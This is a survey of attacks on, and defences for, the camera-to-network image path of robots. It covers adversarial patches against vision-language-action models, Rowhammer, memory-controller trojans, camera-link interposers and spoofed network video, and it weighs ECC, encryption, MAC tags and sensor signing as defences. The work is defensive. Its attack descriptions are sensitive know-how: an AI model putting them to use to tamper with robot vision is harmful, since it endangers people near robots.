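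### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models can be very sensitive to small, calculated changes. Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, a widely used model, on simulated tasks with a robot arm. Without an attack, the model failed 23.5% of the time. Random noise of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 raised the failure rate only to about 25%. A perturbation with the same limit, computed in six steps, made every attempt fail. The attacker needed the weights of the part that processes images, but not those of the language model. The attack computed a new perturbation for every image, which is possible in a simulation that can be paused but much harder on a moving robot.

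Fixed patches are more practical. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch computed from the first part of a task and applied to all later frames. It significantly reduced success rates in simulation and on a real robot. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that works without prior knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm. Some attackers may not need gradients. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a pattern for a ball in the robot's workspace, designed using only the model's outputs.

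In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave objects adversarial surface textures that caused up to 96.7% of attempts to fail. With these robots too, a perturbation that works at one moment may have little effect at another, so they concentrated on the frames that affect the robot's behaviour most, such as the start of a grasp or a lift. An attacker who could change only a few frames would presumably choose the same moments.

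A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes images that make a model stop acting, with an average success rate of 76.2% in tests on three models. A motionless arm is often safe, but not if it has to move out of someone's way. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead counted violations of safety rules, such as bringing a knife too close to a person or moving too fast. They used PGD to alter the camera images of simulated robot arms, and between 50% and 67% of attempts led to a violation, depending on the type of hazard. They designed the attack to produce smooth movements because limits on motor speed and acceleration could easily counter abrupt ones.

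Ordinary camera faults give some idea of what cruder tampering would do. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models that succeeded in 92% to 99% of simulated tasks under normal conditions. When frames were temporarily black or noisy, they succeeded in 68% to 86%. When one of the two cameras supplied old images, success fell to between 17% and 35%. A robot can apparently recover more easily from briefly losing its view than from acting on a plausible but outdated one. An interposer that redirects reads to an old frame would give the robot such an outdated view. But the figures for old images combine short delays with frozen and replayed views, so they don't show how much harm a single frame from 100 ms earlier would do. In 200 trials with a real robot arm, the effect of old images varied with the task and the model.

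## Which memory protections would stop or reveal the change?

Many robot computers have some protection against memory errors, but most of it is meant for random faults or Rowhammer and does nothing against an attacker who controls the memory controller or sends false pixels through it. A cryptographic tag could reveal tampering by a malicious controller, a Rowhammer program, an interposer or a peripheral if the tag covered the pixels, their address and the frame number, and if a circuit outside the memory controller checked it. No published robot design appears to protect camera frames this way, although researchers have simulated most of the parts.

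### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits computed from the data. The usual type repairs any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards probably use this type, with one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data, or about five pixels of a colour image. If three or more bits in a block flip, the error can look like a single flip elsewhere, and the "repair" then damages another bit.

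This is good protection for a frame with few weak cells. At the density that Hu, Brown and colleagues found on graphics cards, a full-HD frame has about six weak bits in 388,800 blocks. If they are randomly distributed, the chance that any two are in the same block is about

15 / 388,800 ≈ 1 in 26,000,

because six bits form 15 pairs. ECC would therefore almost always repair every flip.

The most vulnerable card that Lin and colleagues tested, an RTX A5000, had far more weak cells. In a quarter of a gigabyte with ECC off, they found 306 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. At that rate, an area the size of a full-HD frame would contain about seven blocks that ECC couldn't repair, but an attacker would need much longer to find and flip them all than the frame stays in memory.

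On an RTX A6000 with ECC on, the attack produced about one error an hour that ECC detected but couldn't repair. Each one made the graphics card abort its programs and stop working until someone reset it, so a robot that relies on the card for vision would be unable to see until then. The card took about 10 ms to stop, and programs kept using the corrupted data during that time.

ECC on servers has similar limits. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Intel servers that used DDR4 memory and found that two bit flips were often enough to make ECC correct the data wrongly. On an idle server, they needed about 2.5 hours on average to get one wrong bit past ECC, which was fast enough for the cryptographic keys they attacked but far too slow for a camera frame. On a busy server, the attack took about ten hours, and the server crashed in five of ten runs.

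The server also logged the errors that ECC repaired during the attack. NVIDIA's cards keep a count of repaired errors, which ordinary programs can read. A sudden rise in that count could therefore warn a robot's operator before any harmful flip gets past ECC.

Many robot boards have a different kind of ECC. Kamadan and colleagues explain that servers keep the error-correcting code in extra chips, while cheaper systems store it in the same memory as the data, which reduces speed. LPDDR4 and DDR5 chips commonly have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the chip without reporting them. On-die ECC didn't stop the Phoenix attack, and it can't detect changes on the wires or in the controller because the chip makes its corrections before the data leave it.

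Ordinary ECC doesn't help against the other attackers, because the code isn't secret. A tampered controller can compute a correct code for false pixels, or change the pixels after checking the code. When a malicious peripheral writes to the frame buffer, an untampered controller adds a valid code to the false data. An interposer that redirects a read to an old frame also returns the old frame's code, which still matches.

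### Refreshing rows before they flip

Other defences try to prevent Rowhammer flips by refreshing threatened rows early. The oldest is target row refresh, the built-in defence that Half-Double got around. It relies on the chip's record of heavily used rows, which is so small that an attacker can fill it with harmless ones. On the Hynix server modules that Kamadan and colleagues examined, the record held only one row per bank.

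DDR5 introduced refresh management, in which the controller counts how many times it opens rows in each bank and, after a set number, gives the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues point out in *McSee* that the DDR5 standard requires controllers to do this. However, Marazzi and colleagues found that the resistance of DDR5 in ordinary systems didn't come from refresh management commands, which suggests that manufacturers had improved target row refresh instead.

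Per-row activation counting, or PRAC, is more precise. The chip keeps a counter for every row, and when a count gets too high, it signals the controller to pause, then refreshes the neighbouring rows. Marazzi and colleagues consider a principled defence of this kind mandatory for future memory. According to Google, DDR5 systems on the market when Phoenix became public lacked PRAC, which was due in later DDR5 and in LPDDR6. PRAC was still optional in DDR5 in July 2026, according to *Rowhammer*, which Cojocar and Leong (2026) wrote for Intel. The JetRacer, the Yahboom X3 and the Raspberry Pi 5 use older types of LPDDR, so their owners can't rely on PRAC.

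These defences take time away from normal memory access. Bits in newer chips can flip after about a tenth as many accesses as in chips made around 2012, so newer chips need more preventive refreshes. In *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency*, Olgun, Tuğrul and colleagues (2025) simulated chips far more prone to bit flips than those made in 2020. In the worst cases, preventive refreshes took up 43% of the memory banks' time with refresh management and 19% with PRAC. On a robot, such delays could make the network miss its 33 ms deadline.

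Tripling the normal refresh rate is a simple stopgap for existing DDR5 systems. It stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. Software can also look for the many cache misses that hammering causes, but Kamadan and colleagues note that one such tool, ANVIL, gives false alarms and can miss slower attacks. False alarms seem especially likely on a robot, since a camera pipeline also moves large amounts of data through memory.

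Refresh-based defences can also help against a peripheral that hammers its own region of memory, because the chip responds to rows being opened, whichever device opens them. They have no effect on an interposer, a tampered controller, or a peripheral that writes directly to the frame buffer.

### What encryption does to a changed pixel

Memory encryption stops an attacker without the key from writing a chosen picture, but it doesn't detect changes. A common method, AES-XTS, encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes:

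C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original data, C is what DRAM stores, E is encryption with the secret key, T is a value derived from the block's address, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. If an attacker changes one bit of C, about half the bits of the decrypted block change unpredictably. With AES-XTS, the flip therefore turns about five pixels into noise, whereas in unencrypted memory it would change one colour of one pixel.

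Encryption could make the input tensor more vulnerable to bit flips, although a few noisy pixels would hardly affect most networks. A 16-byte block of the tensor holds four 32-bit floating-point numbers. If a flip randomizes the block, there is a nearly 90% chance that at least one value exceeds a million or isn't a valid number. Any flip in the tensor could then make the output for that frame meaningless, whereas without encryption the flip would have to hit one particular bit of a value. This follows from the number format, and nobody appears to have tested it on a robot. Google likewise concludes that encryption without a cryptographic integrity check offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer.

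Replaying old data is a more serious problem. The AES-XTS tweak, T, depends on the address but not on the time, so an old encrypted block still decrypts correctly if an attacker puts it back at the same address. Intel says its AES-XTS encryption provides no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access.

Encryption would still make an attack with an interposer harder. If the interposer redirects a read to a neighbouring buffer, the processor decrypts the old frame with the wrong value of T and gets noise. To show the network an intact old frame, the attacker would have to stop the new frame from overwriting it. A tampered controller could do this without the key by dropping the camera's writes.

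Many research designs use counter mode instead of AES-XTS. It encrypts the address and a version number to produce a string of apparently random bits, called a pad, and combines the pad with the data:

C = P ⊕ pad

This is fast because the chip can compute the pad while it waits for the data. But flipping a bit of C flips exactly the same bit of P, so an attacker who knows that part of the picture shows a white wall could replace those pixels with chosen ones without knowing the key. Counter mode therefore needs a separate check that the data are unchanged.

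### Tags and version numbers

A message authentication code (MAC) provides that check. When the chip writes a block, it computes a tag:

tag = H(C, address, version)

H is a function that uses a secret key, and the version number increases every time the chip writes to that address. When the chip reads the block, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored tag. An attacker who changes the data can only guess the new tag, with a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing an 8-byte tag correctly.

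H includes the address so that an attacker can't move a valid block to another part of the picture. The version number keeps an old block and its old tag from matching, but only if the attacker can't change that number. If it is in DRAM, an attacker can restore the old block, tag and version together.

Processors that protect general-purpose memory therefore use an integrity tree. Each tag at the lowest level covers a group of version numbers, each tag at the next level covers a group of those groups, and so on up to a single value on the chip, which the attacker can't reach. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree in which each node has eight branches. Four levels cover 128 MB and six cover 8 GB. Reading one block may require several extra reads to check the path to the top, although a cache can avoid some of them.

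With the common choice of an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes, a full-HD frame needs

6,220,800 / 64 × 8 = 777,600 bytes

of tags, or about 0.78 MB. At 30 frames a second, the chip has to write an extra 23 MB every second and read the same amount back. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, give the same 12.5% increase in memory traffic for tags of this size. Storing a 7-byte version number for every block, as Intel's SGX does, would add another 0.68 MB per frame, even without the tree.

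Larger blocks need fewer tags:

| One 8-byte tag for every | Tags per full-HD frame | Extra memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 97,200 | 777,600 bytes | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 12,150 | 97,200 bytes | 1.6% |
| Row of pixels | 1,080 | 8,640 bytes | 0.14% |
| Whole frame | 1 | 8 bytes | Almost none |

The disadvantage of a large block is that the chip has to read all of it to check any part. The pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues uses only the lower half of each frame, so a single tag for the whole frame would force it to read the upper half as well. One tag per row would avoid this with very little overhead. Choosing a block size is harder inside a neural network. *Seculator* (2022) argues that 512-byte blocks are impractical for modern image networks because each layer reads data in a different order. Lee and colleagues' review of secure hardware cites a method for choosing the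 blocks that improved performance by up to 33% on the same accelerator.

Server memory could store the tags without extra traffic because its modules carry eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, exactly enough for an 8-byte tag per 64 bytes. CSI:Rowhammer, a design that Kamadan and colleagues discuss, replaces the ordinary ECC with a cryptographic code that can repair any single flip and is very likely to detect any larger number of flips. Most robot boards have no extra memory chips for check bits, so their tags would take up ordinary memory.

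### Using the frame number as the version

Protecting camera frames takes less overhead than protecting general memory because the camera hardware writes them in a predictable order. An ordinary program can write to any address at any time, so the processor has to store a version number for every block. A camera writes each pixel only once per frame, so all the blocks in a frame can share one version number, the frame number, and the chip needs no integrity tree.

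Hua and colleagues showed that this works for a similar device, a hardware video decoder. The decoder writes to each address once per frame, and the version number consists of the video stream number and the frame number. Decoding some frames requires earlier or later ones, but the decoder can calculate their numbers from the current frame. The researchers added the scheme to the encryption of an open-source H.264 decoder with three frame buffers. In a simulation of the circuit, the decoder worked correctly and never used the same version number twice for an address.

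Applying the idea to a camera is an inference, but the two devices use memory in much the same way. The main difference is that a robot often skips frames, so the program would have to read the newest frame's number from a source the attacker can't change, such as an on-chip register that the camera hardware updates. If the driver kept the number in DRAM, an attacker could replace it along with the frame.

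The number must also never repeat under the same key. A 32-bit counter lasts about four and a half years at 30 frames a second, but if it returns to zero whenever the robot restarts, old frames become valid again. Creating a new key at every start would prevent this.

The necessary circuit is fast enough for a camera. Hua and colleagues cite a ready-made unit for reconfigurable chips that encrypts and authenticates 8 gigabits a second. Full-HD video at 30 frames a second produces 1.5 gigabits a second, so the unit could handle both writing and reading with capacity to spare. But it would add about 16% to the main logic of the neural-network accelerator they used.

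### What protection costs an accelerator

Neural-network accelerators can apply the same principle to their own data. *GuardNN* (2020) and MgX build version numbers from a few on-chip counters. In MgX, a feature map's version number combines the input image's number with the layer's number, while all the weights share one number until someone loads a new model.

Hua and colleagues simulated both kinds of protection on an accelerator with two memory channels. General-purpose protection with an integrity tree made inference 15% slower and increased memory traffic by 29%. MgX made inference less than 1% slower and increased traffic by 0.8%, which is what one would expect from one 8-byte tag per kilobyte.

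Xuan and colleagues later compared several schemes on 13 networks, including ResNet-18 and a small object detector. They simulated a server accelerator based on Google's first TPU and an edge accelerator based on a Samsung phone chip. The edge accelerator is closer to the hardware in a robot.

| Protection | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, edge |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
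| Integrity tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MgX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MgX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | Under 1% | Almost none |

Even the scheme that slows processing the most might be acceptable on a small robot. The car in Nguyen and colleagues' log needs 17 to 22 ms for each frame. A 21% increase would raise that to 21 to 27 ms, still within the 33 ms limit. This is a rough estimate because the car uses different hardware.

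SeDA reduces traffic by using the ⊕ operation to combine the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one. It includes each block's position in its tag because ⊕ gives the same result in any order. Without the positions, an attacker could rearrange the blocks, moving pieces of a camera frame around, and the combined tag would stay the same. The chip can't complete the check until it has read the whole layer, so a robot using this method would have to hold back the steering command until the check had finished.

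None of these designs protects a camera frame all the way to the neural network. In MgX, a remote user encrypts the input and sends it to the accelerator over a secure channel. On a robot, the image signal processor may rewrite the frame, the main processor may shrink it, and the GPU then reads the result. Each of these units would have to check the tags on the version it reads and create new ones for the version it writes. If a unit lacked the key, an attacker could change the picture at that step without being detected.

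### Why the position of the check matters

A tag exposes a compromised memory controller only if the controller can't create valid tags itself. If the encryption and tagging circuit sits between the processor and the controller, the controller handles only encrypted pixels and tags. A trojan in the controller could destroy a frame or hold it back, but the circuit would detect a forged or outdated frame when the data returned.

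If the same circuit is inside the controller, the trojan can insert the patch after the circuit has checked and decrypted the frame, as the frame travels to the accelerator. The network then receives an altered frame even though the cryptography worked correctly. Protection inside the controller is still useful against Rowhammer and interposers, because these attacks change the data after the controller has encrypted and tagged it.

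Hua and colleagues, like Xuan and colleagues, assume that the accelerator is trustworthy and that everything outside it may be hostile. On a Jetson-style chip, where the GPU shares a memory controller with other units, checks inside the GPU would therefore protect against a tampered controller. They wouldn't necessarily help against the attacker described by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, because that attacker supplies a memory controller as part of the accelerator. The chip's designer would then have to keep the keys and checks out of the purchased part.

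A circuit that tags every write would give a malicious peripheral's false pixels a valid tag. The tag would reveal them only if the circuit used separate keys, so that the peripheral couldn't write with the camera's key. An IOMMU that keeps the peripheral out of the frame buffer is a simpler first barrier.

Encryption and tags don't hide which addresses the processor reads and writes, so a trojan could still recognise a camera's regular writes and choose when to destroy a frame. Oblivious RAM prevents this by making the sequence of memory accesses independent of what the program is doing, but Lee and colleagues note that it greatly increases delay and memory traffic. Lighter methods add dummy requests or shuffle accesses around the boundaries between layers. These might keep a trojan from detecting the end of a network, but they wouldn't hide a camera that writes to the same few buffers 30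 times a second. If the robot checks tags and can cope with a missing frame, there is little reason to use either method.

### What robot boards offer

Some server processors offer cryptographic integrity protection for main memory. Intel lists an integrity mode for its fifth-generation Xeon chips and for Xeon 6 chips with performance cores, and says the mode can add protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. A small delivery robot is unlikely to use either kind of chip.

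Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these memory protections on robot-class chips. NVIDIA's advice to switch on ECC suggests that at least some Jetson modules have an ECC setting, but ECC wouldn't reveal a frame deliberately altered by a tampered controller or a peripheral.

Even if a data sheet lists memory encryption, the builder still has to find out whether the chip adds tags, whether the tags include a version number, and whether the circuit that checks them is separate from the memory controller. The table shows why these details matter when a malicious peripheral can write to the frame buffer.

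| Protection | Tampered controller | Rowhammer | Interposer | Malicious peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | No protection | Repairs most isolated flips | Doesn't detect old frames | No protection |
| Refresh-based defences | No protection | Prevent many flips; PRAC should prevent more | No protection | Only limit hammering |
| AES-XTS, outside the controller | Prevents chosen pixels, but not noise or old frames | Turns a flip into a noisy block | Prevents chosen pixels, but not noise or old frames | No protection if all writes use the same key |
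| Tags without a version number, checked outside the controller | Reveal changed pixels, but not old frames | Reveal flips | Reveal changed pixels, but not old frames | Reveal new pixels, but not old frames, if the camera has its own key |
| Tags with the frame number, checked outside the controller | Reveal changed pixels and old frames | Reveal flips | Reveal changed pixels and old frames | Reveal both if the camera has its own key |
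| Tags with the frame number, checked inside the controller | No protection | Reveal flips | Reveal changed pixels and old frames | Reveal both if the camera has its own key |

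## Can a robot prove that the frame it reads is the one the camera took?

A camera can attach a cryptographic tag to every frame, which lets the robot's processor check that the frame arrived unchanged. In products now on sale, this check covers the frame only until it reaches the processor's chip. The frame then goes into DRAM, where an attacker can still alter it, and software resizes it, so the tag no longer matches the image the network reads. No published robot design appears to extend the proof to the network's input, although researchers have built camera modules that extend it part of the way.

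### Changing the picture before it reaches memory

The link between camera and computer is easier to attack than the memory. Tags on memory don't protect against false pixels inserted on that link, because the chip would compute valid tags for them as they entered DRAM.

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put a small Linux board, such as a Raspberry Pi, between a USB camera and the computer that detects objects. The board adds a fixed perturbation to each image and appears to the computer as an ordinary camera. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer's operating system, but does need the detector's weights to compute the perturbation in advance.

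The researchers measured the effect on recordings from a driving simulator. The detector reported an average of 346 objects per image on the map they had used to compute the perturbation. On six other maps it reported between 25 and 100, few of which matched its detections in the unaltered images. A robot that suddenly detected a hundred objects would probably stop, so this attack seems better suited to disabling a robot than to steering it.

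Standard CSI-2 links are open to similar attacks. Wu and colleagues cite another group that used an FPGA to insert single-coloured strips into images from a MIPI camera. An attacker may not need custom hardware. Jang points out that shops sell adapters that turn HDMI video into a valid CSI-2 signal, so a laptop playing a video could take the camera's place.

If the camera sends its frames over a network, an attacker doesn't have to touch the cable to tamper with them. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, assumed that an attacker had taken over another device on a car's Ethernet network. Their test car, a Kia Niro, had a camera that used GigE Vision, a standard for sending video over Ethernet. The attack tool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or a patch. For stripes and patches, it sent false packets with the right frame number ahead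 of the genuine ones.

An object detector recognised the inserted stop signs and red lights, but the researchers didn't connect the detector to the car's brakes. The attack works with an ordinary picture of a stop sign and needs no adversarial perturbation.

### How a sensor authenticates a frame

In *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors* (2023), Fowler, Chen and Johnson describe how a typical secure camera works. All three are engineers at OmniVision, which makes image sensors.

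1. At start-up, the sensor sends the processor a certificate containing the sensor's public key and the manufacturer's signature. The processor checks the signature with a key in its own permanent memory.
2. The processor generates a random secret key, encrypts it with the sensor's public key and sends it to the sensor. Only the genuine sensor can decrypt it.
3. For each frame, the sensor generates a nonce, a number it uses only once, and computes a tag from the secret key, the nonce and the pixels.
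4. The sensor sends the frame, the nonce and the tag. The processor recomputes the tag and compares the two.
5. After a set number of frames, the processor generates a new key, in case an attacker has learned something about the old one from electrical or other physical leaks.

The tag is a MAC, which can also protect memory. If the nonces are random, the processor must store every nonce used with that key, or an attacker could resend an old frame with its old nonce and tag. Jang suggests using a counter that increases with each frame as the nonce, so the processor only has to store the last value.

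A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead of a shared secret. The sensor computes a hash, a short digest of the frame, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Apple uses this method for its Reference Images, according to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026). The sensor generates its keys during manufacturing and computes

σ = Sign(R ∥ h),

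where R is the raw frame, h is a digest of the time and other data, and ∥ joins the two. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, report a prototype that also signs data inside the sensor.

A MAC takes less computation than a signature, and it is enough for steering because only the robot's own processor has to check the frame. After an accident, a signature would be stronger evidence. The processor has the MAC key and could have computed a valid tag for a false frame, but it couldn't have forged the sensor's signature.

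The private key has to stay inside the hardware. Jang notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which made the cameras' authentication systems worthless.

Many sensors lack the computing power to tag the whole image, so they tag only part of it. If the sensor tags x of the y pixels, chosen at random, an attacker who changes one pixel goes undetected with probability 1 − x/y. Fowler and colleagues call this very poor security, but a single pixel rarely matters to a robot. If the sensor tagged a random tenth of the rows in each frame, a patch 50 rows high would go undetected with probability

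0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or in one frame out of 200. A fixed pattern would be much weaker, because an attacker who knew it could change only the untagged rows.

Transmission errors can also make a frame fail the check, and the tag doesn't show whether the cause was a flipped bit or an attack. Fowler and colleagues estimate that a car's camera sends 10¹³ bits an hour. At a rate of one error in 10¹² bits, about ten frames an hour would fail. Adding two bytes of error-correcting code to every 16 bytes of data would reduce this to less than one failure in 73,000 years, if the errors are independent, but would increase the amount of data by an eighth.

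### What the camera industry offers

The MIPI Alliance added a checksum and a frame counter to CSI-2 in 2021, according to Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021). These detect transmission errors and lost or repeated frames, but an attacker can easily compute a correct checksum for false pixels.

The MIPI Alliance added cryptographic protection in October 2024 with three specifications. One of them, version 2.0 of the Camera Service Extensions (CSE), adds message authentication codes (MACs) and optional encryption to the video. A fourth specification, released in December 2025, protects the commands sent to the camera. In *What's New in MIPI Security*, the alliance announced updates for 2026 that would halve the number of exchanges needed before secure video can start. Only alliance members can read the specifications.

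A product can support CSE 2.0 without protecting every pixel. *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation* (Pisipati and Elias) lists several levels of protection, from encryption and tags for the whole frame, through tags for selected rows or blocks of pixels, to no protection. The camera and the processor agree on a level before the video starts. *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025) explains that partial protection helps limit power use, heat and network traffic. At 30 frames a second, one 16-byte tag per frame adds only 480 bytes a second, so most of the overhead comes from computing the tags.

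Several products are available or planned, mainly for cars. OMNIVISION announced an 8-megapixel sensor with CSE 2.0 for mass production in the second half of 2024, and a successor, the OX08D20, for the last quarter of 2026. onsemi (2023) described sensors that prove their identity to the processor and protect the video with a MAC. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* describes a CSE 2.0 design that chip makers can license for the processor's side of the link. Hawkes and Wietfeldt also mention drones and industrial robots as applications for secure cameras.

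A robot builder needs a processor that can check the tags as well as a camera that creates them. In Jang's prototype, the camera receiver on a Raspberry Pi didn't support the packet types intended for extra data, so he had to send the tag as image data.

The prototype was also too slow. Its FPGA needed about ten million clock cycles to tag one frame of 1920×1232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that would require a 300 MHz clock, faster than the circuit could run. Jang's conclusion that general-purpose FPGAs can't authenticate high-resolution video in real time seems too pessimistic, since the FPGA unit that Hua and colleagues cite is fast enough for full-HD video.

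### Where the proof ends

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* says its protection extends from "silicon to silicon", meaning from the sensor chip to the processor chip. Pisipati and Elias show that the receiving processor checks the tag, decrypts the frame if necessary and passes on plain pixels. After the processor has accepted the frame, a tampered memory controller, an interposer or a malicious peripheral can still change those pixels if they are stored in unprotected DRAM.

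The sensor's tag covers the raw frame, but colour processing and resizing change the data. Even one changed bit invalidates the tag, so the robot can't keep it and use it later to check the network's input.

One remedy is to store the raw frame with its tag and check it immediately before use. A trusted circuit would read the frame from DRAM, check it and pass the same copy to colour processing, resizing and the network. If the frame were read from DRAM again after the check, a trojan could return the true frame for the check and a false one for the network.

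This requires trusted image processing between the memory and the accelerator, as well as enough space on the chip for the checked copy. A raw 640×480 frame at one byte per pixel takes 307,200 bytes, slightly more than the largest on-chip buffers that Hu, Zhao and colleagues considered. If each row had its own tag, the circuit could process a few rows at a time, but the robot would have to wait for the last check before acting on the frame.

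A trusted unit could instead process the frame and sign its own output. *ProvCam* describes a camera module that does this for video. An FPGA prototype caused negligible delay, used little extra energy, and needed a moderate amount of extra hardware. A similar module could send a robot the finished 224×224 picture, so the accelerator would only have to check 150,528 bytes. But the builder would have to update the camera whenever a new network needed a different crop or size, and other programs might still need the full picture.

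Apple uses a remote server to check the sensor's signature, develop the raw frame into a normal picture and sign the result. A robot with only 33 ms for each frame could hardly rely on a remote server.

Jang proposes a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the operating system. It protects the frame from malicious software, but not necessarily from a tampered controller, because the isolated memory may be in the same DRAM. The chip would still have to tag that memory.

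The most direct solution is to keep the frame out of DRAM altogether. The chip could shrink the picture as the rows arrive and pass it straight to the accelerator. Bilinear resizing needs two rows at a time, or

2 × 640 × 3 = 3,840 bytes,

and the finished picture brings the total to about 154 KB. That might fit, but it would use much of the space the accelerator needs for weights and feature maps. The feature maps might still go through DRAM, so a trojan could still set parts of them to zero.

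### Checks that need no signature

A builder can also look for tampering even if the camera has no key. The hardest tampering to detect is by a trojan like the one Hu, Zhao and colleagues designed, which leaves the frame in DRAM intact and alters only the data the accelerator receives.

Peri and Wool proposed changing the width of every frame at random. The robot asks the camera for a width a few pixels below the maximum and checks that the next frame matches. With b random bits per frame, there are 2ᵇ possible widths. The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two requested widths. It should therefore detect a false frame of fixed width with probability

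(1 − 1/2ᵇ)².

The researchers tested this on the road by inserting whole frames.

| Random bits per frame | Possible widths | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 16–19% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 39–44% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 69–75% |

Peri and Wool say the results closely match the theory, although detection with two bits was clearly lower than predicted. A detection rate of 70% per frame would still be enough against this attack. They estimate that a car needs at least 2.58 seconds to stop, which is 52 frames at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest undetected series was four frames.

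Inserted stripes and patches don't change the declared width, so the check misses them. But if the attacker assumes the wrong width, each row of the false picture shifts sideways relative to the one above, and the colours change. The detector then usually failed to recognise the stop sign. An attacker who can read the commands to the camera could avoid this by preparing a version of the picture for each width.

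The memory trojan would pass the width check because the frame in DRAM is genuine. Its patch wouldn't be distorted either, since every picture has the same size after resizing. Random widths might hinder a peripheral that writes a patch into the camera's buffer without knowing the width. A two-pixel error in the width would shift the last row of a 50-row patch by 98 pixels relative to the first. But many drivers pad the rows to a fixed length, which would prevent the distortion.

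Software can also compare successive frames for sudden changes. Peri and Wool found that this detected whole false frames well, but it was no better than guessing at detecting small patches in a large public collection of driving videos. The comparison wouldn't detect the memory trojan at all if the software read the genuine frames from DRAM.

Comparing the network's output with another sensor's readings is more promising, because it can reveal an error wherever it arises. If a trojan hides a person from the network, lidar, which measures distances with laser light, should still detect an obstacle. But lidar can't detect whether a traffic light is red. Peri and Wool also argue that many vehicles are programmed to brake if a single sensor detects a danger with high confidence, so a second sensor wouldn't prevent a stop caused by a false sign.

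The second sensor's data must also take a different route. On a Jetson board, the lidar and both cameras would normally share one memory controller, so a tampered controller could in principle alter the data from all three. A separate small computer for the second sensor would avoid this, but it would add weight, power use and expense. Small, consistent errors may still go unnoticed, as they did when OpenPilot combined camera and radar data.

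The robot could also send known test images through the whole path, from the camera to the network's output, and compare the result with a stored answer. One test a second would use one frame in 30. A dormant trojan would pass, but if a trigger activated it for several seconds and it altered every image, a test would probably reveal it within a second. If a trojan altered single frames at random, each altered frame would have a 29 in 30 chance of missing the test.

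An attacker could design the trojan to recognise a fixed test image, because the circuit already compares parts of each image with stored fragments. The test images should therefore vary and resemble ordinary scenes. The control software must also ignore the network's output for the test images, or the robot could brake for an obstacle that exists only in the test.

Reading the buffer twice and comparing the results would reveal bits that changed between the two reads, as long as the second read came from DRAM, not a cache. The check wouldn't reveal a change made before the first read. The memory trojan would also go undetected if it altered only the accelerator's reads, because the processor would receive the true frame both times.

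A better version would have the accelerator compute a checksum of its input and the processor compute one from its own read of the same buffer. If the trojan altered only the accelerator's data, the checksums would differ. As with a signature, the accelerator must compute the checksum from the same copy it feeds to the network. A trojan could still defeat the check by altering both reads or the checksum itself, which may also pass through DRAM. Nobody appears to have tried using test images or comparing checksums against a memory trojan.

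### False images with valid signatures

A signature proves that a particular sensor produced the pixels, but not that they show the scene correctly. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues used radio interference to insert pictures into the output of 15 commercial CCD cameras without touching them. The inserted pictures made vision software detect road objects and fires that didn't exist. The interference affects the electrical signal before the camera converts it into numbers, so any signature computed afterwards would cover the false picture. CCD sensors are now used mainly in professional and scientific cameras, so the results don't show that a typical robot's CMOS camera is vulnerable.

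*CamPI* describes an attack that sends interference through the camera's power supply to create stripes in the image. The researchers optimised these stripes to mislead image classifiers, first in a simulation with seven classifiers and then in physical experiments. Shielding and power filters would be more relevant defences than cryptography, because the sensor would correctly sign whatever values it measured.

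The false lane lines that Nguyen and colleagues projected onto the floor would appear in correctly signed frames, and lidar wouldn't reveal them because the floor is flat. A frame showing the picture that activates a memory trojan would also carry a valid signature, because the picture really is in front of the camera.

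## What should the builder of a robot do first?

A builder should first block the attacks that require no special hardware skill. Malicious software, a swapped camera or a card in an open port can all change the images a robot receives more cheaply than a tampered memory controller can, and most of the settings that block them take only engineering time. The design should also include from the start a separate controller that limits speed and force, because it reduces the harm from all of these attacks. Protecting the frames and checking the designs inside purchased chips cost much more and are worthwhile for fewer robots.

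### Which attackers are likely

Nobody appears to have published comparable costs for the different routes, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the equipment, time and skill each route needs.

| Route | Access needed | Cost | Control over the picture | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | Network, Bluetooth or software update | Low once someone has found a flaw | Complete | Moderate |
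| Pattern, mirror or projector in front of the camera | None | Very low | Limited | High, because the video shows it |
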